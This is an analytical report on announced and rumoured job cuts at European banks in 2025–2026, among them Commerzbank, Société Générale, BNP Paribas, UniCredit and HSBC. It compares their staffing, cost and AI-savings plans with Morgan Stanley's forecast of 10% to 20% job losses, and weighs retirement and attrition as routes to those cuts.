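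The bank has made less than half of its planned job cuts, but its return on equity was already 12.5% in the first nine months of 2026, above its 2028 target of 12%. Higher income explains much of this. In February the bank expected about €6.4 billion from its main interest business in 2026, not counting NIBC. By November it expected more than €6.9 billion including NIBC, which it attributed partly to favourable interest rates. This supports the unions' argument that the bank could afford to keep more people, at least while rates stay where they are. If rates fall, the bank will depend much more on the remaining 2,800 cuts to keep its return above 12%.

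## Commerzbank: two rounds of cuts and a takeover

Commerzbank, Germany's second-largest listed bank, announced 3,900 job cuts in February 2025 and about 3,000 more in May 2026. Unlike ABN Amro, Commerzbank did not subtract new hiring from its figures, so they are a poor guide to how far its workforce will shrink. The Italian bank UniCredit was trying to take over Commerzbank throughout this period, which gave management a reason to promise savings whether or not AI made them possible.

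### How 3,900 cuts can leave the total unchanged

On 13 February 2025, Commerzbank (2025) said it would cut about 3,900 full-time equivalent (FTE) jobs by 2028, some 3,300 of them in central staff functions and operations in Germany. It said the group would still employ 36,700 FTE worldwide because it would hire elsewhere, such as at its international locations and at mBank, its Polish subsidiary.

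| | FTE |
|---|---|
| Workforce at the start | 36,700 |
| Cuts in central functions and operations in Germany | −3,300 |
| Other cuts | −600 |
| Hiring needed to keep the total constant | +3,900 |
| Workforce in 2028 | 36,700 |

The gross cut is 10.6% of the workforce, slightly more than the 10% in Morgan Stanley's first forecast. The net cut is zero, but the German workforce still shrinks, by between 3,300 and 3,900 if all the new jobs are abroad.

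The effect on European bank employment depends on where Commerzbank hires. Replacing a German job with one at mBank in Poland leaves the European total unchanged, but replacing it with one at an "offshore" subsidiary may reduce that total, even though Commerzbank's own headcount stays the same.

As at ABN Amro, jobs that only move abroad are not lost to AI. But mBank is hiring because its business is growing, with revenues up 38% in 2024. Its new staff do different work from the German staff, so technology could have made some of the German jobs unnecessary. Commerzbank attributed the cuts to both digitalisation, citing AI as one example, and greater use of international locations. It did not say how many jobs each would remove.

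The bank's costs follow the same pattern as its headcount. Group costs in the first quarter of 2026 were €1.72 billion, level with a year earlier (Commerzbank, 2026). Without mBank they fell by about 3%, which means mBank's own costs rose by about 13%. Commerzbank also said that hiring at its shoring locations, the centres to which it moves work, had offset some of the savings on personnel.

On 14 May 2025, Commerzbank (2025) agreed with its employee representatives on how employees in Germany would leave. The main methods are early retirement and partial retirement, in which older employees reduce their working time before they stop. The bank can also offer severance pay to people who agree to leave. It expected restructuring charges of around €700 million for the whole programme, or about €179,000 for each job cut.

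### Momentum 2030

On 8 May 2026 Commerzbank extended its strategy by two years, named it "Momentum 2030" and announced about 3,000 further job cuts across the group. This time, the bank said new hiring would only partly offset the cuts. The workforce should therefore shrink, but the announcement does not include a net figure.

Computer Weekly's *Commerzbank to cut 3,000 jobs as it ‘leverages AI even more’* put the cut at around 8% of the workforce, which is consistent with a base of 36,700 FTE. The two rounds total 6,900 jobs, or 19% of that base, close to the top of Morgan Stanley's range of 10% to 20%. But the bank planned to replace all 3,900 jobs from the first round and some of the 3,000 from the second, so its net reduction would be less than 8%, below the bottom of the range.

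The May plan came 20 days before Morgan Stanley's analysts widened their forecast, so it is a fair test only of the original 10%.

Commerzbank plans to invest around €600 million in AI from 2026 to 2030, or about €120 million a year. Computer Weekly divided the sum over four years, but the period covers five. The plan relies largely on AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Commerzbank wants them to handle whole processes, such as switching accounts, checking customers' identities and documents, and drafting contracts.

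Commerzbank expects AI to free about 10% of its capacity, equivalent to about 3,700 of its 36,700 full-time-equivalent jobs. It intends to redeploy part of that capacity, for example by giving sales staff more time to advise customers. On the bank's own estimate, then, AI alone would remove fewer than 3,700 jobs and would not produce a 10% staff cut by 2030.

This estimate is compatible with the 30% efficiency gain that Morgan Stanley's analysts mention if that gain applies to only a third of the bank's work. The main difference from the forecast is that Commerzbank does not plan to turn all of the freed time into job cuts.

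Commerzbank wants to lower its cost-to-income ratio from about 53% in 2026 to 43% in 2030, while increasing revenue from €13.2 billion to €16.8 billion. Those targets imply costs of about €7.2 billion in 2030, slightly more than the €7 billion expected for 2026, so the whole improvement comes from higher revenue. The job cuts help to keep costs level while wages rise and the business grows. If revenue stayed at the 2026 level, the bank would have to cut its costs by 19% to reach 43%.

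### What the €500 million could contain

Commerzbank expects its AI projects to generate around €500 million a year in "additional value" from 2030, a broader term than cost savings. Santander expects more than €1 billion of annual "business value" from data and AI by 2028, which Computer Weekly reports includes both lower costs and higher revenues. Commerzbank's announcement does not divide its €500 million between the two.

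If each position costs €108,000 a year, as a money laundering checker does at a Dutch bank, cutting 3,000 positions would save roughly €324 million a year, or 65% of the €500 million. The rest would have to come from extra revenue, lower loan and fraud losses, or non-staff savings. The estimate probably overstates what AI would save through job cuts, because AI is not behind all 3,000 cuts and call centre workers usually cost less than compliance specialists. New hiring would reduce the saving further.

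If all €500 million were cost savings, it would equal about 7% of the bank's planned costs in 2030, within the 4% to 9% that Morgan Stanley's analysts expected European banks to save. At €324 million, the share would be 4.5%, near the bottom of that range.

The bank has to spend the €600 million before it receives the full benefit. If the forecast is right, the added value at the 2030 rate would repay the investment in little more than a year, but investors cannot check the forecast until the plan ends.

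### Call centres and IT contractors

The May announcement linked the 3,000 cuts to the bank's "continued transformation", not to AI specifically. A week later, chief executive Bettina Orlopp told the German news agency dpa that AI would account for a large share of the cuts, though she did not give a figure (*Commerzbank boss says AI to drive large share of planned job cuts*, 2026). She added that the technology's effect was greater than the bank had expected a year earlier.

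Orlopp also said the bank wanted to protect its core workforce and would focus the cuts on external call centre capacity and outside IT contractors. Both are plausible targets for AI, which can answer routine customer questions and write code. But the bank had already planned in February 2025, before it raised its expectations of AI, to rely less on external service providers and do more of their work at its own international locations.

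It is debatable whether contractors belong in a count of bank jobs. They do work that the bank needs, and they may lose their livelihood when it stops paying for that work. If they are left out, a bank can also make its workforce look smaller by outsourcing. But an external call centre agent works for another company, which may move them to a different client. Official statistics would usually record a dismissal there as a job lost in business services, not in banking.

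As with ABN Amro's first cuts, Commerzbank's cuts to contractors do not count towards Morgan Stanley's forecast if the forecast's staff total covers only employees. If half of the 3,000 positions being cut were contractors', for example, Commerzbank's gross cut to its own staff would be 1,500 jobs, or 4% of 36,700, instead of 8%.

The expected cost of the programme suggests that many employees will go too. Retail Banker International, citing Reuters, put the restructuring costs at about €450 million, or €150,000 per position. Banks do not normally pay severance or early retirement to another company's staff. If half of the positions belonged to contractors and the money went only to employees, each departing employee would receive €300,000, far more than the first-round average of €179,000. The €450 million may include other expenses, such as ending contracts and closing offices. But Commerzbank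 also said it would rely on retirement programmes, attrition and the age of its staff, which all apply to its own employees.

### Job cuts as a defence against UniCredit

UniCredit's chief executive, Andrea Orcel, began pursuing Commerzbank in 2024 by quietly building up a stake and then buying shares that the German state was selling, according to Gulf Times' *UniCredit, Germany reach deal on Commerzbank takeover* (2026). Both rounds of cuts came after that, and Commerzbank announced the second in the same week that UniCredit formally opened its bid. The offer valued the bank at €37 billion, less than its market value.

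Retail Banker International described the cuts as part of an effort to stay independent. Orlopp made the same connection when she presented the new targets, saying, "Every alternative must be measured against this." A management team facing a hostile bid has a strong reason to promise shareholders as much as it credibly can. It also risks little by making a promise about 2030, because shareholders have to decide on the bid years earlier.

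However, Commerzbank was cutting jobs long before UniCredit became involved. Earlier in the decade it cut 10,000 jobs, about a third of its German workforce. Orlopp said AI had proved more powerful than expected, which may also explain why the second round came only 15 months after the first.

The 2028 targets in the two plans help to separate these motives. In February 2025 the bank expected 2028 revenues of €14.2 billion and a cost-to-income ratio of around 50%, which implies costs of about €7.1 billion. In May 2026 it raised expected revenues to €15 billion and lowered the ratio to 48%, which implies costs of about €7.2 billion. Planned costs for 2028 therefore did not fall, despite the additional cuts. Commerzbank's improved offer to shareholders depended on faster growth, and the savings from the cuts presumably help to fund higher wages, investment in AI and hiring elsewhere. The bid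 probably explains why the bank published new targets in May 2026 and why they were so ambitious. It is a less convincing explanation for the 3,000 job cuts, which look more like a continuation of earlier policy with better technology.

### UniCredit's plan for 7,000 job cuts

Orcel had published his own proposal for Commerzbank in April 2026. It included €1.3 billion in cost savings and 7,000 job cuts, separate from UniCredit's programme for its own staff. The savings equal about 19% of Commerzbank's expected 2026 costs, and the job cuts equal about 19% of its 36,700 full-time equivalent positions.

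UniCredit's figure of 7,000 cuts is more than double Commerzbank's 3,000 but close to the 6,900 in both rounds together. The right comparison depends on whether UniCredit's figure includes the 3,900 cuts that Commerzbank had already announced. If it does, Orcel was asking for 3,100 more, and Commerzbank announced 3,000 a few weeks later. If it does not, the two sets of cuts add up to 10,900, or 30% of the workforce. Retail Banker International does not say whether the 7,000 includes the earlier cuts, or whether it is gross or net.

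The €1.3 billion in savings cannot come from pay alone, because it works out at €186,000 a year for each of the 7,000 jobs, well above the €108,000 used earlier. Orcel also wants a smaller foreign network. Observers expect him to merge Commerzbank with HypoVereinsbank (HVB), UniCredit's subsidiary in Munich, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Bund trifft Einigung mit Unicredit bei Commerzbank-Übernahme*. A merged bank would need only one head office, one risk department and one set of computer systems.

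As with UBS and Credit Suisse, such cuts would come from a merger rather than from AI, though the causes would be hard to separate because a department can introduce AI while merging with its counterpart. Orlopp called the proposal "effectively a shrinkage strategy for our business model", although her own plan also removed thousands of jobs.

### How the resistance ended

UniCredit controlled around 30% of Commerzbank in May 2026 and nearly 50% by November. The German government, which owned about 13% from its rescue of the bank in the financial crisis, was still calling UniCredit's approach hostile in July. Commerzbank's management changed course first. By the beginning of September it was looking for a joint strategy with UniCredit, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Orlopp mahnt Unicredit* (2026).

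Finance minister Lars Klingbeil demanded guarantees for jobs and for Frankfurt as a location when he met Orcel that month, as ntv's *Klingbeil zieht bei Treffen mit Unicredit rote Linien* (2026) reported. The European Commission cleared the takeover in mid-November without raising competition concerns, according to MOZ's *EU gibt Unicredit grünes Licht für Commerzbank-Übernahme*. The US Federal Reserve and the ECB's banking supervisors had also approved it by the time the government and UniCredit announced an agreement on 19 November.

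Klingbeil obtained firmer commitments on Frankfurt than on jobs. In a letter to him, Orcel promised that the merged German bank would have its headquarters in Frankfurt. He also pledged investment there, including an innovation centre, and support for Commerzbank's business with medium-sized companies. The German business will remain listed. In return, the government dropped its demand to appoint two members of Commerzbank's supervisory board.

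Klingbeil cited "clear commitments" to employees' rights and to continued dialogue with the works council. Ostfriesen-Zeitung and trend's *Einigung mit Unicredit bei Commerzbank-Übernahme* (2026) both pointed out that he did not specifically address whether UniCredit would rule out compulsory redundancies. Orcel's plan still included about 7,000 job cuts on the day of the agreement, and the bank could make them while respecting employees' rights if it followed the agreed procedures.

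Sascha Uebel, head of Commerzbank's works council, said that existing labour agreements remained in force. If UniCredit respected them, he told Reuters, "there may not be years of confrontation ahead". The agreements include the framework for the 3,900 cuts. Commerzbank had also settled the main points of the second round with employee representatives before announcing it. These agreements mainly govern how people leave, so they may make UniCredit's cuts slower and more expensive without preventing them.

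### Which plan stands

Momentum 2030 was still Commerzbank's plan in early December 2026, so the 3,000 job cuts and the AI investment still stand for now. In a late November letter, the bank told staff that responsibilities and decision-making had not changed and that projects would continue at full speed, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Commerzbank beruhigt Personal*.

They may soon change. Sturm and Weyer (2026) reported in *Unicredit-CEO soll Aufsichtsratschef bei Commerzbank werden* that UniCredit received the final clearance in November and wants to take control in January 2027. UniCredit has requested an extraordinary shareholder meeting, where it wants to replace nine of the ten shareholder representatives on Commerzbank's supervisory board and make Orcel the board's chairman. In a German company, the supervisory board appoints and dismisses the management board, which runs the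 business.

UniCredit then also requested votes of no confidence in all seven members of the management board, including Orlopp. Under German law, such a vote can give the supervisory board grounds to dismiss them before their contracts end. A decision is due in early February, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Unicredit will Misstrauensvotum gegen ganzen Coba-Vorstand*.

Orcel intends to carry out his own strategy once he has control, but Commerzbank said in November that it would develop a joint one with UniCredit. The number of cuts could still change. Adding Commerzbank's planned cuts to UniCredit's 7,000 could count the same jobs twice, so any count of announced job losses should include only one of the two.

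## French and Italian banks: cuts through retirement and union agreements

In Italy, UniCredit reduces its workforce by agreeing departures with the unions, paying older employees to retire early and hiring apprentices, a very different approach from the one it proposed for Commerzbank. Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank, does much the same. The French banks Société Générale and BNP Paribas rely more on not replacing people who leave. Morgan Stanley expected most of the cuts in Europe to happen in these ways. But many of the people who leave have to be replaced, so the net cuts are much smaller than the number of departures.

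### Société Générale: 1,800 posts and no exit scheme

Slawomir Krupa became chief executive of Société Générale in 2023 and promised that September to cut costs by €1.7 billion by 2026, compared with 2022. The bank's *2026 Strategic Plan* (2023) also set a target of below 60% for the cost-to-income ratio. The first large job cuts followed in 2024, when the bank said it would remove 947 head-office posts, 5% of the staff there, through internal transfers and voluntary departures, according to an AFP story on the news site Zawya. The programme began before banks were promising large savings from AI, and it was halfway through when Krupa said in March 2025 that "nothing is sacred".

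On 22 January 2026, three weeks after newspapers reported Morgan Stanley's forecast, Société Générale (2026) presented employee representatives with a plan to cut a net 1,800 jobs in France in 2026 and 2027, entirely through attrition and internal moves. The cuts equal about 1.5% of the group's worldwide workforce of about 119,000.

The 1,800 posts are a larger share of the French workforce, at 4.5%. *Société Générale shares rise after announcement of 1,800 job cuts* (Hajdari, 2026), a Euronews story based on a statement from the CGT union, gives that workforce as around 40,000. Management told the unions that about 5% of French staff leave each year, or about 4,000 people over two years, so the bank has to leave 45% of those vacancies unfilled. It has announced only two years of cuts, but if it kept up that pace for five, it would cut 4,500 posts, or 11% of its French jobs, slightly more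 than Morgan Stanley's original 10%.

AI plays a small part in the bank's explanation. Almost 2,000 employees contributed several thousand ideas for saving money. The list of measures includes procurement, simpler processes and pooled teams, and ends with more automation and use of AI. More than half of the cuts are in the French retail bank's organisation, with 650 posts at local level and 340 at its national headquarters. The bank is merging its 11 French regions into nine and removing layers of management, neither of which requires AI.

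The January plan excluded the branches, so the 650 local posts are presumably in regional offices. But in November the bank was planning to close 148 sites, including 40 branches, from the second quarter of 2027, according to an unnamed source in Boursorama's *La Société Générale veut fermer 148 sites dont 40 agences* (2026).

The CGT objected mainly to the timing. Société Générale had signed a new employment agreement with three unions on 15 December 2025, five weeks before it presented the cuts. The CGT said management had waited until it had dismantled the guarantees in the previous agreement, which ran from 2019 to 2025. The new agreement favours retraining and internal moves, and the bank offered no early retirement or voluntary exit scheme with the cuts. Management replied that normal turnover made such schemes unnecessary. Both sides may be right, because turnover of 5% a year is more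 than enough to deliver the cuts, and an employee whose post disappears now has to accept another job inside the bank or leave without a special payment.

The bank's costs were 4.1% lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, though mostly for other reasons. S&P Global mentions the sale of businesses and a technology overhaul in which the bank cut its technology suppliers from more than 700 to five.

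AI became more prominent in Krupa's next plan, which he presented in September 2026. Société Générale's *Strategy 2029* (2026) lists the "gradual and responsible acceleration" of AI among its ways to lower costs, along with simplification and other technology. The bank wants costs below €16.3 billion in 2029, about 2% less than in 2026, and a cost-to-income ratio below 55%. It also expects revenue to grow by about 3% a year, which would improve the ratio much more than the cut in costs.

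The plan's summary gives no figure for job cuts. Mireille Herriberry, an official of the union FO, writes in *La Banque fait des économies...les salariés en paient le prix !* (2026) that the bank counts on attrition for part of its savings. Herriberry puts the total savings at €1.9 billion and the gains from AI at €500 million to €600 million by 2029. A 2% fall in costs is about €330 million, so the remaining €1.6 billion or so would offset rising wages, other inflation and new investment. If the AI gains are all cost reductions, they make up between a quarter and a third of the savings and equal 3% to 3.6% of the bank's costs. That is just below the 4% to 9% that Morgan Stanley's analysts forecast for European banks.

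### BNP Paribas: €2.4 billion from support functions

BNP Paribas has published a much larger savings target than Société Générale, but it has not published a figure for job cuts. La Lettre's *BNP Paribas boss plans major austerity drive from 2027* (2026) reported on 9 October that the bank's chief executive, Jean-Laurent Bonnafé, wants to lower its cost-to-income ratio to around 50% under the plan for 2027 to 2030. The ratio was 58% in the third quarter of 2026.

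BNP Paribas said with its third-quarter results that it plans to save €4 billion over three years, €2.4 billion of it in support functions, according to Toulon in *BNP Paribas' 2030 priorities*, a story on eFinancialCareers. Bonnafé had told investors in the summer that the bank had identified more than 80% of the available savings, and that a quarter of them should arrive by the first quarter of 2027. Toulon infers from the size of the savings that the plan "probably means making a lot of cuts".

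Staff account for 61% of European banks' costs. If they account for the same share of the €2.4 billion in savings, and each job costs €108,000 a year (the figure used earlier for Dutch compliance staff), the savings would equal roughly 13,600 jobs, or 7% to 8% of a workforce of about 180,000. The number could be higher because many of the bank's support staff work in countries with lower pay, or lower if the bank saves more on software and suppliers.

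"Shoring", which Commerzbank also uses, is one of the main items in the savings plan. Toulon's headline presents this as less offshoring. In a list of savings, it could equally mean that the bank will send more work to cheaper countries, in which case jobs would leave France or Belgium but remain at BNP Paribas. The two policies would have opposite effects on European employment.

The bank signed an AI partnership in 2024 with Mistral, a French developer of language models. The Next Web calls the partnership "unusually visible" and links it to the bank's cost-cutting. In October 2026 the bank added a five-year partnership with Google for its Gemini models. Neither partnership has a published jobs target.

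Herriberry reports that BNP Paribas expects AI to generate €750 million in savings and revenue in 2026. She puts the bank's total new cost savings for the year at €600 million, so the AI figure must include revenue or savings from earlier years. It is therefore a poor guide to how many people the bank will need.

### UniCredit: a smaller back office, but not a much smaller bank

UniCredit wants to halve the back office's share of its staff, from 50% to 25%, according to the Morgan Stanley note described by eFinancialCareers. This sounds like a large cut in jobs, but a bank can change the share in several ways. Take a bank with 1,000 employees, 500 of them in the back office:

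- If it moves 250 people from the back office to jobs with customers, the share falls to 25% and nobody leaves.
- If it removes 100 back-office posts and moves another 175 people, the share also falls to 25%, and the bank has 10% fewer employees.
- If it moves nobody, it has to remove 333 back-office posts to reach 25%, a third of all its jobs.

UniCredit has already made a similar change in Italy, where it employs about 30,000 of its 70,000 people. Casadei's *UniCredit, new generation relay with 505 departures and 494 hirings* reports that central functions fell from 52% of the staff to 30% with Andrea Orcel's reorganisation. In about four years, 8,000 people left and 5,000 joined, according to Casadei's *UniCredit hires 500 young people and brings 7 out of 10 bankers*, which draws on an interview with Ilaria Maria Dalla Riva, the bank's head of personnel in Italy. If those figures cover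 all arrivals and departures, the Italian workforce was about 33,000 when Orcel arrived in 2021.

| UniCredit in Italy | 2021 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central functions | 17,000 | 9,000 | −8,000 (−47%) |
| Branches and other work with customers | 16,000 | 21,000 | +5,000 (+31%) |
| All staff | 33,000 | 30,000 | −3,000 (−9%) |

The table is a reconstruction from rounded numbers. Dalla Riva says central functions shrank by 20%. Taken literally, that would leave them with 45% of the staff, so she probably means percentage points. Some of the change may come from reclassifying jobs. But central functions clearly shrank much more than the bank as a whole, losing almost half their people while the bank lost less than a tenth.

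UniCredit retrained 1,000 people from central functions for jobs in the business, and says that simpler and more automated processes freed the equivalent of 2,500 people's time for customers. Most of this happened before banks made much use of generative AI, so UniCredit can shrink its back office quickly with older technology, and it has chosen to use much of the freed capacity elsewhere.

The latest union agreement, from the end of 2025, hardly changes the number of employees: 505 people (484 FTE) will leave voluntarily and 494 will be hired. Of the new employees, 436 are apprentices under 30, who will join the sales network and can expect permanent jobs. The other 58 places are for women who have suffered violence and for children of women killed in such violence, under an agreement across the Italian banking industry. The hires replace 98% of the people leaving. The union Fabi gives a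 rate of 102% because it divides the number of people hired by the FTE leaving.

The figure of 505 exits overstates the cut, because the bank loses only 11 people overall. It still saves money, since a young apprentice costs less than an employee near retirement. The agreement also helps make the workforce younger. The share of UniCredit's Italian staff under 35 has risen from 7% to 15% since Orcel arrived.

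UniCredit aims for group costs of about €9.2 billion in 2028 and below €9 billion after 2030. AI should lower net costs by €400 million to €500 million over five years, according to Quartr's *UniCredit (UCG) Morgan Stanley European Financials Conference 2026 summary* (2026). That is 4% to 5% of the 2028 cost base, at the low end of the analysts' forecast. At €108,000 per job, the savings equal 3,700 to 4,600 jobs, or 5% to 7% of the workforce, if they come entirely from pay. The AI savings UniCredit expects would therefore not account for a 10% staff cut on their own.

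Intesa Sanpaolo is replacing a smaller share of its departing staff than UniCredit. Under an October 2024 agreement with its unions, about 7,000 employees in Italy will leave voluntarily by 2027, and the bank will hire 3,500 young people. That is one hire for every two departures, compared with five for every eight at UniCredit since 2021. The net reduction of 3,500 is about 5% of Intesa's Italian staff.

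### Why these banks rarely dismiss people

European law makes mass dismissals slow, and national rules often make them expensive. A 1998 EU directive requires employers planning collective redundancies to consult employee representatives, to try to reach an agreement with them, and to notify a public authority. According to The Next Web, works councils and collective bargaining make rapid cuts much harder in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain than in the United States.

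In France, an employer with at least 50 staff must draw up a job protection plan (PSE) before dismissing ten or more people within 30 days for economic reasons. The plan must include measures such as retraining and help with finding new work, and the labour authorities must approve it. French law accepts technological change as an economic reason, so a profitable bank could in principle use AI to justify dismissals, though it would first have to try to find other work for the employees. Employers can avoid the procedure by agreeing a voluntary exit scheme with the unions or by not replacing people who leave.

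A French bank must consult its works council even when it cuts jobs through attrition. The council can commission an expert report on a reorganisation, but it can't veto the plan. At Société Générale, management submitted its proposal on 22 January 2026, expected the council to appoint an expert within a week and wanted a final meeting by the end of April. Eurofound, the EU agency that tracks large restructurings, gives 30 April as the start of the job cuts, so consultation delayed them by about three months.

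Italy's banking industry has an early-retirement fund, the Solidarity Fund. An employee within five years of a state pension can leave and receive a monthly allowance until the pension starts. The employer pays for the allowance and continues the employee's pension contributions. Banks usually agree with the unions how many people can use the fund, and then ask for volunteers. If too few come forward, a bank can begin a collective dismissal procedure, which also requires talks with the unions.

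German law gives banks another reason to pay older staff to leave. An employer choosing whom to dismiss among people in comparable jobs must consider their age, length of service, dependants and any severe disability. The longest-serving staff, who are often the most expensive, are therefore the hardest to dismiss. A works council can also demand a social plan. Commerzbank's early and partial retirement programmes help it avoid both problems.

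Banks can still make a 10% cut over five years under these rules, because that is long enough for several rounds of consultation. ABN Amro and Commerzbank have planned cuts on that scale. The rules mainly affect who leaves, because they encourage banks to rely on people who are willing to go instead of choosing the posts that AI has made unnecessary.

### What retirement alone could remove

Morgan Stanley's analysts based their optimism on the age of bank staff. Across European banks, 27% of employees are over 50 and only 15% are under 30, according to eFinancialCareers. Almost 20% of staff at French banks are over 55. At some Italian banks, such as Banco BPM, 60% are in their fifties. The analysts wrote that the ageing workforce could "roll off organically over the next five years through natural attrition alone".

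Retirements will come from the 27% who are over 50, but most of them will not reach retirement age within five years. Someone who is 51 today will be 56 at the end of the period.

How many do so depends on how their ages are spread. If everyone retires at 65 and the 27% are spread evenly between 50 and 65, each year of age contains 1.8% of all staff, and the five oldest years contain 9%. But the numbers probably fall with age, because some people retire early or change career. If they fall in a straight line to zero at 65, the five oldest years contain a ninth of the group, or 3% of all staff.

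An early-retirement scheme raises these numbers sharply. If staff can leave at 60, everyone now 55 or older can go within the five years. The last two columns of the table are based on the assumption that banks hire five people for every eight who leave, as UniCredit did in Italy.

| Spread of ages between 50 and 65 | Retire at 65, none replaced | Retire at 60, none replaced | Retire at 65, five in eight replaced | Retire at 60, five in eight replaced |
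|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 9% | 18% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| Thinning out with age | 3% | 12% | 1.1% | 4.5% |

If banks replaced nobody, normal retirement would remove between 64,000 and 191,000 of the 2.12 million jobs in the January forecast. Even the higher figure is slightly below the 212,000 job losses that Morgan Stanley first forecast. Retirement at 60 would remove between 254,000 and 382,000 jobs, which is within the wider range from May, but only if every eligible person accepted and banks filled none of the vacancies. If banks replaced leavers at UniCredit's rate, all four figures would be below 10% of the 2.12 million jobs.

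The result for retirement at 60 also includes a one-off effect, because banks would be bringing forward departures otherwise due in the early 2030s. They could not repeat the cut in the following five years.

Individual banks differ widely from the averages. At a French bank with 20% of its staff over 55, spread evenly up to 65, half of that group would reach 65 and retire within five years, which is 10% of the workforce. At Banco BPM, 60% of staff are in their fifties, so none of them will turn 65 within five years. If they could all leave at 60, and their ages are evenly spread, 30% of the bank's staff could go in that time. UBS has less room for such cuts, since only 22% of its staff are in their fifties.

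Resignations matter more than retirements at a bank with normal turnover. With turnover of 5% a year, Société Générale could cut 10% of its jobs over five years by leaving 40% of vacancies unfilled. That is slightly below the share it leaves unfilled now, so the cut is realistic without any exit scheme. A 20% cut would nearly stop recruitment, as it would at Lloyds. European banks already have almost two employees over 50 for every one under 30.

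### The wrong people may leave

Retirement removes staff by age, whether or not AI can do their work. Morgan Stanley's age figures include retail banking, where many older employees advise customers in branches. If half of a bank's staff work in the back office, as at UniCredit, and retirements are spread evenly, a bank that loses 9% of its workforce to retirement loses only 4.5% from the back office. The other 4.5% work with customers, so the bank has to replace them, close branches or retrain back-office staff to take their jobs.

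Retraining is slow. UniCredit retrained 1,000 people in four years, about 3% of its Italian workforce. Moving a payments clerk to a branch also requires a vacancy near the clerk's home, which is easier to find in Milan or Paris than in a small town. Valérie Migrenne, head of personnel for Société Générale's French network, promised staff a post that matches their skills "within their local employment area", according to the CGT's account in Hajdari's story. That promise limits which jobs the bank can offer each person.

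Herriberry objects that the work remains when a post is left vacant. The remaining staff take it on, and new technology specialists cannot fill a gap in a branch. She says attrition could become a "creeping PSE", in which a bank shrinks as much as it would through mass dismissals without giving employees the rights that come with a formal plan. FO wants banks to record which posts go, where the work moves and how long it takes. The objection is strongest where staff leave before the software meant to replace them is ready, and banks that depend on attrition have little control over that timing. It is weaker where software already does the work, as UniCredit says its automated processes do.

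French banks replace most of the people who leave. They hired 34,400 people in 2025, according to Herriberry's figures, but their total staff still fell by 0.7%. That is about a third of the 2% annual decline that the January forecast implies.

LCL, the retail bank of the Crédit Agricole group, may reduce its staff needs faster. Herriberry reports that in May 2026 LCL gave investors a target of halving the human workload in customer service by 2028, partly by moving customer contact from branches to call centres. She does not report a corresponding target for the number of jobs. She complains that managers boast of productivity to investors but speak differently in wage talks.

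### The price of early retirement

Ordinary retirement costs a bank little but is too slow to produce the larger cuts. Early retirement is faster but more expensive. Commerzbank's two programmes cost €150,000 and €179,000 for each post cut.

If European banks paid €150,000 each to half of the 212,000 people in the first forecast and the rest left without a payment, the total cost would be about €16 billion. That is 8% of a year's profit at the large euro area banks, so the sector could afford it. At a saving of €108,000 a year per job, a bank would recover each payment in about 17 months, provided the post stayed empty.

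If the bank replaces the person who left with an apprentice who costs half as much, it saves €54,000 a year and needs almost three years to recover the payment. Agreements like UniCredit's, under which the bank replaces nearly everyone who leaves, therefore save much less than the number of exits suggests.

Early retirement also brings forward a departure that would have happened anyway. If the bank pays €150,000 to someone who would have retired two years later, it saves €216,000 in employment costs, a net gain of only €66,000, even if it never fills the post. The Italian fund reduces this problem because the employer pays the allowance only until the pension begins, so releasing people closer to retirement costs less.

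## HSBC and Standard Chartered: European banks with most of their staff elsewhere

HSBC and Standard Chartered have their head offices in London, but most of their employees work outside Europe. The consultation rules and early-retirement schemes that shape job cuts in France, Germany and Italy therefore affect them less. Standard Chartered has announced a target for job cuts by 2030. HSBC has announced only a savings programme, although in March 2026 unnamed sources said it might cut about 20,000 jobs.

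### What HSBC has announced

In early 2025 HSBC, Europe's largest bank, promised to cut its annual costs by about $1.5 billion by the end of 2026, and expected to spend $1.8 billion on restructuring to do so. HSBC's *Interim Report* (2026), published in August, raised the target to around $2 billion because steps taken by June would save $1.7 billion a year. By late October that figure had reached $1.9 billion, chief financial officer Pam Kaur said in *【削減成本】滙控CFO郭珮瑛：即將完成20億美元削成本計劃*, a report by the Hong Kong business channel Now財經台.

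Kaur attributed the savings to a reorganisation that removed overlapping jobs, changes in senior posts, and simpler products and processes. She did not mention AI. Scottish Financial News' *HSBC considers 20,000 job cuts as Elhedery bets on AI* reports that the number of managing directors had fallen by 15% since the reorganisation began in October 2024, and that the bank had spent $1 billion on restructuring by the end of 2025, mainly on severance pay.

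HSBC's staff figures also suggest that the people who left were highly paid. The bank spent $10.6 billion on pay and benefits in the first half of 2026, or about $103,000 a year per FTE. At that average, it would have to cut 16,600 jobs to save $1.7 billion through pay alone, but its workforce fell by only about 5,000 in the year to June 2026. The comparison is rough because some cuts came earlier and the bank was hiring in other areas.

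The $2 billion target is 5.7% of HSBC's yearly costs, within the 4% to 9% that Morgan Stanley's analysts expected European banks to save. HSBC has nearly reached the target, mostly by reorganising, so a saving of that size at another bank is not, on its own, evidence that AI is working.

HSBC's total costs are still rising. On the August results call, HSBC (2026) said that inflation, investment and other items had added 5% to costs in the first half of the year, while the programme had cut them by 3%. The bank plans to use the additional savings to support growth.

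### The report of 20,000 job cuts

The larger figure comes from Bloomberg's *HSBC ‘mulls deep job cuts from multiyear AI-fueled overhaul’* (2026), published on 19 March. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that chief executive Georges Elhedery was considering deep job cuts over the coming years and was counting on AI to shrink the middle and back offices. Jobs without customer contact in the bank's global service centres would be among the most affected. One of the people said the changes could affect around 20,000 roles over three to five years. HSBC declined to comment.

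That would be 9.6% of the 208,720 full-time-equivalent staff HSBC employed at the end of 2025, almost exactly the share Morgan Stanley had forecast in January for the whole sector. But the story only weakly supports the forecast, because the review was at an early stage, the bank had made no final decision, and the number came from a single unnamed person.

The 20,000 also covered more than jobs replaced by AI. Some of the reduction would come from not replacing people who leave, and some might come from selling or closing businesses. As with ABN Amro's sale of Alfam, a sale may move jobs to another bank rather than eliminate them.

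The day before, Kaur had told a Morgan Stanley conference that HSBC could use AI to lower costs in customer service centres, customer identity checks and transaction monitoring. Bloomberg's sources described the same kinds of jobs, but Bloomberg does not report that she gave a number.

Other outlets soon made the figure sound firmer. Free Malaysia Today's *HSBC mulls deep job cuts as AI overhaul unfolds*, a Reuters story, has "around 20,000 roles" in the text but "over 20,000 employees" in the summary above it. Scottish Financial News wrote "up to 20,000". People Matters used the headline "HSBC joins AI-driven layoffs trend", as though the bank had already decided.

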